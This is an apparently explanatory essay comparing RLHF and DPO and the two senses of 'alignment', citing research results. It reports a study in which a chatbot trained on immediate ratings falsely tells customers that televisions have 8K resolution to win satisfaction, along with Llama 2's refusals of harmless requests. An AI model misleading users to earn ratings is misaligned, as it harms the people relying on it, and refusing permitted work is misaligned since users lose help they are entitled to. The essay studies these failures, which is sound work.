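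The choice of data had a much larger effect than the choice of algorithm. With DPO alone, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. This favours a name based on the data, since the dataset is a better guide to the likely result. But DPO and PPO differed by 12 points in safety on one dataset, which is too much to treat them as interchangeable.

### When the two approaches coincide

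Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that some set of finite rewards fits those choices best. This condition fails when one answer always wins, because no finite reward is high enough. In practice, a trained reward model doesn't reach such extreme scores, which helps keep the policy near the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

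The proof also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers. Shi and colleagues drop this assumption, and ask what happens with unlimited data when a model is too restricted to fit the truth:

| | Reward model can fit the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can fit the ideal distribution** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is as good or better |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF is as good or better | Either can win |

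They confirmed the pattern on a small scale with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. RLHF did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, while DPO did better when they restricted the reward model instead. They cite InstructGPT, whose reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, as an example of how unequal the two models can be in practice.

With limited data, RLHF has a further advantage. A reward model only has to score finished answers, while a policy chooses one token at a time, so the probability of the first token has to reflect the value of everything that could follow. This can turn a simple reward into a complicated target for DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n preference pairs, the error in the learned reward shrinks in proportion to (k log d)/n for a suitably constrained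 reward model, but to d/n at best for DPO once n is large. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 345, while d is 1,000. The proof covers only this artificial task, but in their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 real preference pairs, the reward model also did better than DPO as data became scarce.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can leave a restricted policy not only worse than RLHF would, but worse than it was before training. Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. At the start θ = 0, so each answer has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2.

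Now suppose that nearly all the preference pairs compare A with C. A usually wins, so DPO raises A's probability relative to C's. It can only do this by increasing θ, which makes B, the best answer, less probable. With β = 2, θ ends up near 0.5. The probabilities become 51% for A, 19% for B and 31% for C, and the average reward falls to 1.88. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ, because B has the highest reward. DPO would also have lowered θ if most pairs had compared A with B. The example assumes unlimited data that follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so the failure isn't due to noisy or scarce labels.

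The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the score of each answer in the training data. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes in reward that wouldn't affect which policy RLHF chooses. The numbers can then account for preferences that the policy can't represent. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, to 31.7% with IPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The researchers compared AuxDPO only with other direct methods, so these figures don't show whether it matches PPO.

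In the ideal case, the definition by objective works, and DPO counts as a form of RLHF. But real language models have limited capacity and limited data, so the two procedures can produce different policies from the same preference pairs. The definition by procedure is therefore more useful for predicting or explaining results.

### Training on the model's own answers

DPO ordinarily trains offline, but it can also train online, as PPO does. The current model writes new answers, and developers label them, train the model on the resulting pairs (called on-policy pairs), and repeat the process. If new answers were what made RLHF work, there would be a stronger case for calling this version of DPO RLHF.

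Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice…?*, found that the benefit of training a model on its own answers depends on the model. They trained three models with DPO, either on existing answers from UltraFeedback or on the model's own, and had the same program label both sets. Llama 3 8B's win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 9.5 percentage points with its own answers and 3.1 with the existing ones. Zephyr gained 5.6 points with its own answers and 12.7 with the existing ones. Phi-2, the smallest model, lost 1.6 points with its own answers and barely changed with the existing ones.

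Zephyr did benefit from its own answers after a first round of training on the existing data. A second round on fresh answers added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on existing ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples and only later needs high-quality ones close to what it already writes. They call the later stage "preference fine-tuning", a much narrower use of the term than Lambert's.

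Training DPO on newly sampled answers does not make it equivalent to PPO, however. Shi and colleagues prove that when the policy is too restricted, online DPO can still perform worse than RLHF, even with a sampling method designed to close the gap. When the policy and the reward model have matching limits, online DPO can outperform RLHF. Online training is therefore a poor test of what counts as RLHF, and the procedural definition has to rest on the reward model and the reinforcement learning step.

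### Whether "human" and "preference" still fit

People dispute whether DPO counts as RLHF because it doesn't use reinforcement learning, but the "human feedback" in the name has become just as doubtful. In the UltraFeedback dataset, a language model rates the answers. Ivison and colleagues trained with both PPO and DPO on UltraFeedback and on HH-RLHF, a dataset with human labels. Their PPO run on UltraFeedback used a reward model and reinforcement learning but no human labels, while their DPO run on HH-RLHF used human labels but no reinforcement learning, so neither fits the whole name. Some researchers use the name RLAIF, for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, for training like that PPO run, but Ivison and colleagues preferred "learning from preferences" because, they wrote, that part is always present.

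Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested how little of a preference the method needs. They started from Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning. The standard recipe for its next stage takes 271,000 prompts, collects answers from strong models and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write every chosen answer and an even smaller one write every rejected answer. Nobody, human or machine, compared the two. They then trained on the pairs with DPO and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

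| Training data for Tülu 3 8B | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond supervised fine-tuning | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B chosen over 1B | 81.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B chosen over 1.5B | 83.4% |
| Strong models' answers, judged by GPT-4o | 84.2% |

Llama 3.2 3B scored only 75.7%, so Tülu improved by learning to prefer the answers of a slightly weaker model. Training on the Qwen pairs worked as well as training on the GPT-4o data, with average scores of 63.4 and 63.0 across 11 benchmarks.

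A simpler experiment shows how this can happen. Llama 3.2 3B normally put about six bold headings in an answer. After DPO training to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it produced 81. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading answers reduced the number to 4.4 because the model imitated them, whereas DPO taught it that more headings were better. A difference in quality doesn't always help, though. Training Tülu on pairs of answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 14- or 32-billion one made it worse.

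These results challenge the word "human" more than the word "preference". When GPT-4o judged the Qwen pairs afterwards, it agreed with the assumed order 80.5% of the time, so the labels resemble a judge's preferences even though no judge made them. A definition based on data can still include delta learning, but only if "preference data" means pairs with one answer marked as better, whether or not anyone preferred it.

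## What alignment means when it names this training

People also call all of this training "alignment". Lambert's May 2024 lecture defines the word as training a model "to mirror user desires", with any loss function. In this sense, supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO are all ways to do alignment. Researchers who worry about AI systems with harmful aims use the same word to mean that the finished system is trying to do what people want. Developers can train a model in all these ways without knowing whether it is aligned in this second sense.

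### Alignment as a stage of training

Developers commonly use the term "aligned model." In his April 2024 talk, Lambert used it for the models that people can try out, as opposed to the base models they are built on. The paper on Zephyr, an early DPO model, has the subtitle *Direct Distillation of LM Alignment*, which implies that a small model can learn alignment from a larger one. Hugging Face published its training recipes as *The Alignment Handbook*, and KTO's subtitle is *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization*.

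*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an undergraduate textbook, also calls the stage that uses preference pairs "preference alignment". The 2025 draft treats RLHF and DPO as two versions of this stage, and groups it with instruction tuning as "model alignment". It defines a base model as a pretrained model that has not yet had instruction tuning or preference alignment. It also describes preference alignment as training a separate model to judge answers, which is true of RLHF but not of DPO. The introduction to the August 2026 draft refers more loosely to algorithms "related to reinforcement learning", including both PPO and DPO.

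Training on preferences counts as preference alignment even when the preferred answer contains a false statement, as one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples shows. In a pair adapted from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, someone asks whether ketchup is a smoothie. The rejected answer is "Yes." In the chosen answer, the assistant admits to not knowing, then claims that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". Jurafsky and Martin point out that this claim is false.

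The best argument for the training sense is that it names a goal developers can measure. When OpenAI reported that labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, it could specify who had judged and on which prompts, without having to settle whether a language model has motives. The usage also has a historical basis, because some of the people who developed RLHF were working on the safety problem. Jan Leike and colleagues, for example, titled a 2018 paper *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

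### Alignment as what a system is trying to do

Paul Christiano was the first author of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the 2017 paper that later work on RLHF builds on. He also wrote one of the best-known definitions of alignment in the safety sense. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

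He compares the system to a human assistant. An assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them is aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. Learning about the oranges would make him a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Similarly, a language model that gives the wrong reason why the bread didn't rise, because its training data contained little about yeast, could be aligned. A model that gives the right reason only because right answers earn high ratings might not be. Labellers see only the text of the answers, not what produced it, so the preference data can't distinguish these cases.

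Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise". It's unclear what "trying" means for an AI system, and "what H wants" is even harder to define. He warns against assuming that a system's aim is whatever its training optimized. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible. Similarly, developers who train a language model with PPO know that training raised the score the reward model gives it, but they can't infer from this whether the model now aims at a high score, at what the labellers wanted, or at anything.

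He had earlier written about "the AI control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and switched to "alignment" after some people objected to "control". He didn't mind which word people used, but he insisted that the problem of a system's motives needed its own name. By the time of his 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he was using the more specific term "intent alignment". People tend to shorten both "preference alignment", the training, and "intent alignment", the property, to "alignment", which makes the two easy to confuse.

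Jurafsky and Martin use "alignment" for both a training stage and a broader goal within a single chapter. Their section on safety defines alignment as the goal of getting language models to avoid harm by acting in line with human needs and values, and says they introduced it in their discussion of preference alignment. The same section lists existential risk, the possibility that advanced models will pursue goals of their own and cause mass harm. They don't claim that preference training removes this risk, and they write that current models still show many harms "that we don't know how to mitigate". Still, because the training stage and the problem share a name, a student could easily assume that the training solves the problem.

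### The complaint about style

The shared word "alignment" matters most when training mainly changes how a model sounds. In Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, written 17 months after ChatGPT's release, Lambert discusses RLHF's reputation as "just style transfer" and explains how this can happen. In many preference datasets, GPT-4 chose the preferred answers, and it favours long answers and answers that resemble its own. Training on those choices makes a model more likely to produce text like GPT-4's and less likely to produce text like that of weaker models. The trained model then scores well when GPT-4 is the judge. Researchers reported that 7-billion-parameter models beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, an automatic test that uses such a judge, which Lambert considers impossible in any meaningful sense. The bias towards length became so bad that AlpacaEval's developers added a correction for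 it.

Lambert nevertheless defends style. People value it in books, and he attributes the high ranking of Meta's Llama 3 Instruct on Chatbot Arena to its more enjoyable personality. He also quotes Meta's account of a gain beyond style. Llama 3 could sometimes produce the right chain of reasoning for a problem but didn't reliably select it, and training on preference rankings helped it do so.

His defence answers people who think the training is worthless. It doesn't help anyone who wants to know what a model is trying to do, because a model could be more fun to talk to whatever its aims are. Lambert writes in his slides that life after DPO made it "much easier to get into alignment research". This is plainly true of research on training methods, but someone who understood "alignment" in Christiano's sense would read it as a much larger claim.

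### Llama 2 and the "uncensored" models

Even when "alignment" refers to this training, developers have to decide whose wishes to train for. Meta released Llama 2's chat models in July 2023, and users complained that they refused harmless requests. The standard example was a question about how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a running program. In a slide on the backlash, Lambert asks whether chat models should be "safe" at all and cites Röttger and colleagues, who built the XSTest benchmark to detect exaggerated caution.

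Some developers had already begun to release "uncensored" models, starting with a version of WizardLM in April 2023. They deleted answers containing phrases such as "as a language model" or "Sorry" from the fine-tuning data and trained on the rest. Lambert finds the name confusing because nobody had explicitly censored the models. He prefers "direct" or "unbiased", although calling a model "unbiased" is also a large claim.

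In preference data, this disagreement is about which answer to mark as chosen. For requests the model should refuse, Interconnects describes pairs with a refusal as the chosen answer and a helpful reply as the rejected one. For a borderline request such as the Python question, developers can mark the reply as chosen to make a refusal less likely. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, so alignment in the training sense can produce a model that refuses a great deal or one that refuses almost nothing.

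Lambert's phrase "mirror user desires" seems to favour the uncensored models, since a user who asks a question normally wants an answer. But Meta also had to consider people whom an answer might harm. Christiano's definition doesn't resolve this either, because it doesn't specify whether the operator H is the user or the company.

Jurafsky and Martin raise the same questions when they call alignment "a very underspecified concept". They cite Kirk and colleagues, whose 2023 paper *The Empty Signifier Problem* compares the word to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a term that can unite people because each of them gives it a different meaning. Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to state which aspects of behaviour they mean and who decided what counts as good, but don't propose abolishing the word. A developer could do this by publishing the labelling instructions, including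 the rule for the Python question.

### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it, and that some values can't be traded off on a single scale. They also argue that a theory of how to satisfy preferences doesn't establish which preferences are acceptable. They would instead align a system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards.

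Preference training can accommodate part of this proposal, because labellers can mark an answer as "chosen" for meeting a written standard rather than because they liked it. In constitutional AI, which Jurafsky and Martin also describe, developers write down principles on safety and harm and use them to generate training data. The resulting pairs record which answer follows the principles better, and PPO or DPO can train on them as usual.

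The objection about a single scale is harder to answer. If one answer is kinder and the other more honest, a Bradley-Terry reward model has to represent the choice between them as a difference between two scores. If the labeller picks the more honest answer, the label doesn't record that honesty was the reason, or that the labeller thought something was lost by rejecting the kinder one. DPO removes the separate reward model but uses the same comparison, so it has the same problem.

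### Ratings before the outcome

The choice of word would matter less if models aligned in the training sense were reliably aligned in the other sense too. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a situation in which a model might be aligned in the first sense but not the second. A chatbot advises a customer who has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and who can buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot has a table of each product's true features, while the customer has to ask about them.

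The researchers scored the result by what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,600 when the cheapest suitable product is $1,000 scores 0.625. The researchers collected 10,000 training preferences from a larger language model playing the customer, who judged the service right after the conversation. They then trained Llama 2 7B with PPO and with DPO. In a variant they call hindsight simulation, the simulated customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before judging.

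| Training | When the customer judged | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

For the average to be −0.71, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that failed their requirement, and they were almost perfectly satisfied when they did. In one example, the chatbot told the customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot had the correct table, so Christiano's allowance for an assistant who doesn't know better hardly applies. The same model trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K, which suggests that the error wasn't just a small model misreading the table.

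Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to interact with two versions of Llama 3 8B, both trained with DPO. On a five-point scale, people rated the version trained on immediate judgements at 3.74 and the version trained with hindsight at 3.69. After buyers learned what they had bought, the immediate version's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight version's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the immediate version and 23% for the hindsight version. Training on immediate judgements also hurt performance outside shopping, lowering accuracy from 57% to 50% on the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up information. Accuracy after training with hindsight was 58%.

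PPO did significantly worse than DPO when trained on immediate judgements, perhaps because it was better at finding what pleased the customer. But both algorithms failed with immediate judgements and improved with the other kind, so the experiment is evidence against the common practice of asking for immediate ratings more than against either algorithm. It is also evidence against calling the result aligned, since the model that misled its customers scored higher on the measure used in training.

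### What the preference pairs leave out

A model can also keep a fault that nobody trained it to lose. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, looked for racial bias that appears when a prompt never mentions race. They gave Llama 3 8B pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, followed by words such as "He is". They then compared the probabilities of various personality traits as the next word:

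score = average of log( P(trait after African American English) / P(trait after Standard American English) )

A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference, and a score of 0.69 means the trait is twice as likely after African American English. Before any preference training, the model associated very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. When the tweets didn't match in meaning, it also tended to associate less prestigious jobs with African American English.

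Barnhart and colleagues trained the model on HH-RLHF with DPO, ORPO and RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. None of the three changed the overall pattern. DPO changed the trait scores by 0.175 on average, and by only 0.053 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Bias in response to explicit racial terms changed more easily. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more training, came closest to treating extreme and neutral traits alike, but it associated nearly all of them with Standard American English.

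The researchers conclude that current techniques are inadequate for subtle goals such as this one, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion about the algorithms. HH-RLHF wasn't designed to remove dialect bias, and they trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The pattern persisted when they translated about 75,000 samples into African American English, but those pairs didn't reward equal treatment of the dialects either. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model trained to be "harmless" has lost its prejudices.

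Sometimes preference training works correctly but teaches a model unwanted behavior because the pairs favor it. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops the open Olmo models, describes an investigation by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in which the chosen answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it.

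Goodfire also found that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change nobody would have thought to test for. Goodfire's method predicts such changes from the data before a full training run, which helps because hundreds of thousands of pairs are too many for anyone to check by reading. These findings are a reason to inspect the data before calling the trained model aligned. They don't favor PPO over DPO, since a reward model fitted to the same pairs would learn from the same mistakes.

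### Testing what a model aims at

Better data may not be enough if training also teaches a model to aim at high ratings for their own sake. Researchers could test for this by teaching a model that its grader and its users want different things, then observing which of them it follows.

Such a test would address Christiano's question more directly than a preference score can, because it would separate two aims that usually lead to the same answer. PPO-based RLHF uses the reward model as the grader. DPO has no grader, but the shopping experiment shows that it can also teach a model to please whoever supplies the labels.

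The shopping experiment also gives some encouragement, because the benefits of training with hindsight carried over to other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B only on shopping conversations, yet its average accuracy rose from 44% to 50% on the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness. It also declined to answer 71% of privacy-sensitive questions, up from 62%. Training on immediate judgements lowered the two figures to 43% and 58%. One would expect the gains from hindsight if the model had become more honest, but they don't establish what it is trying to do.
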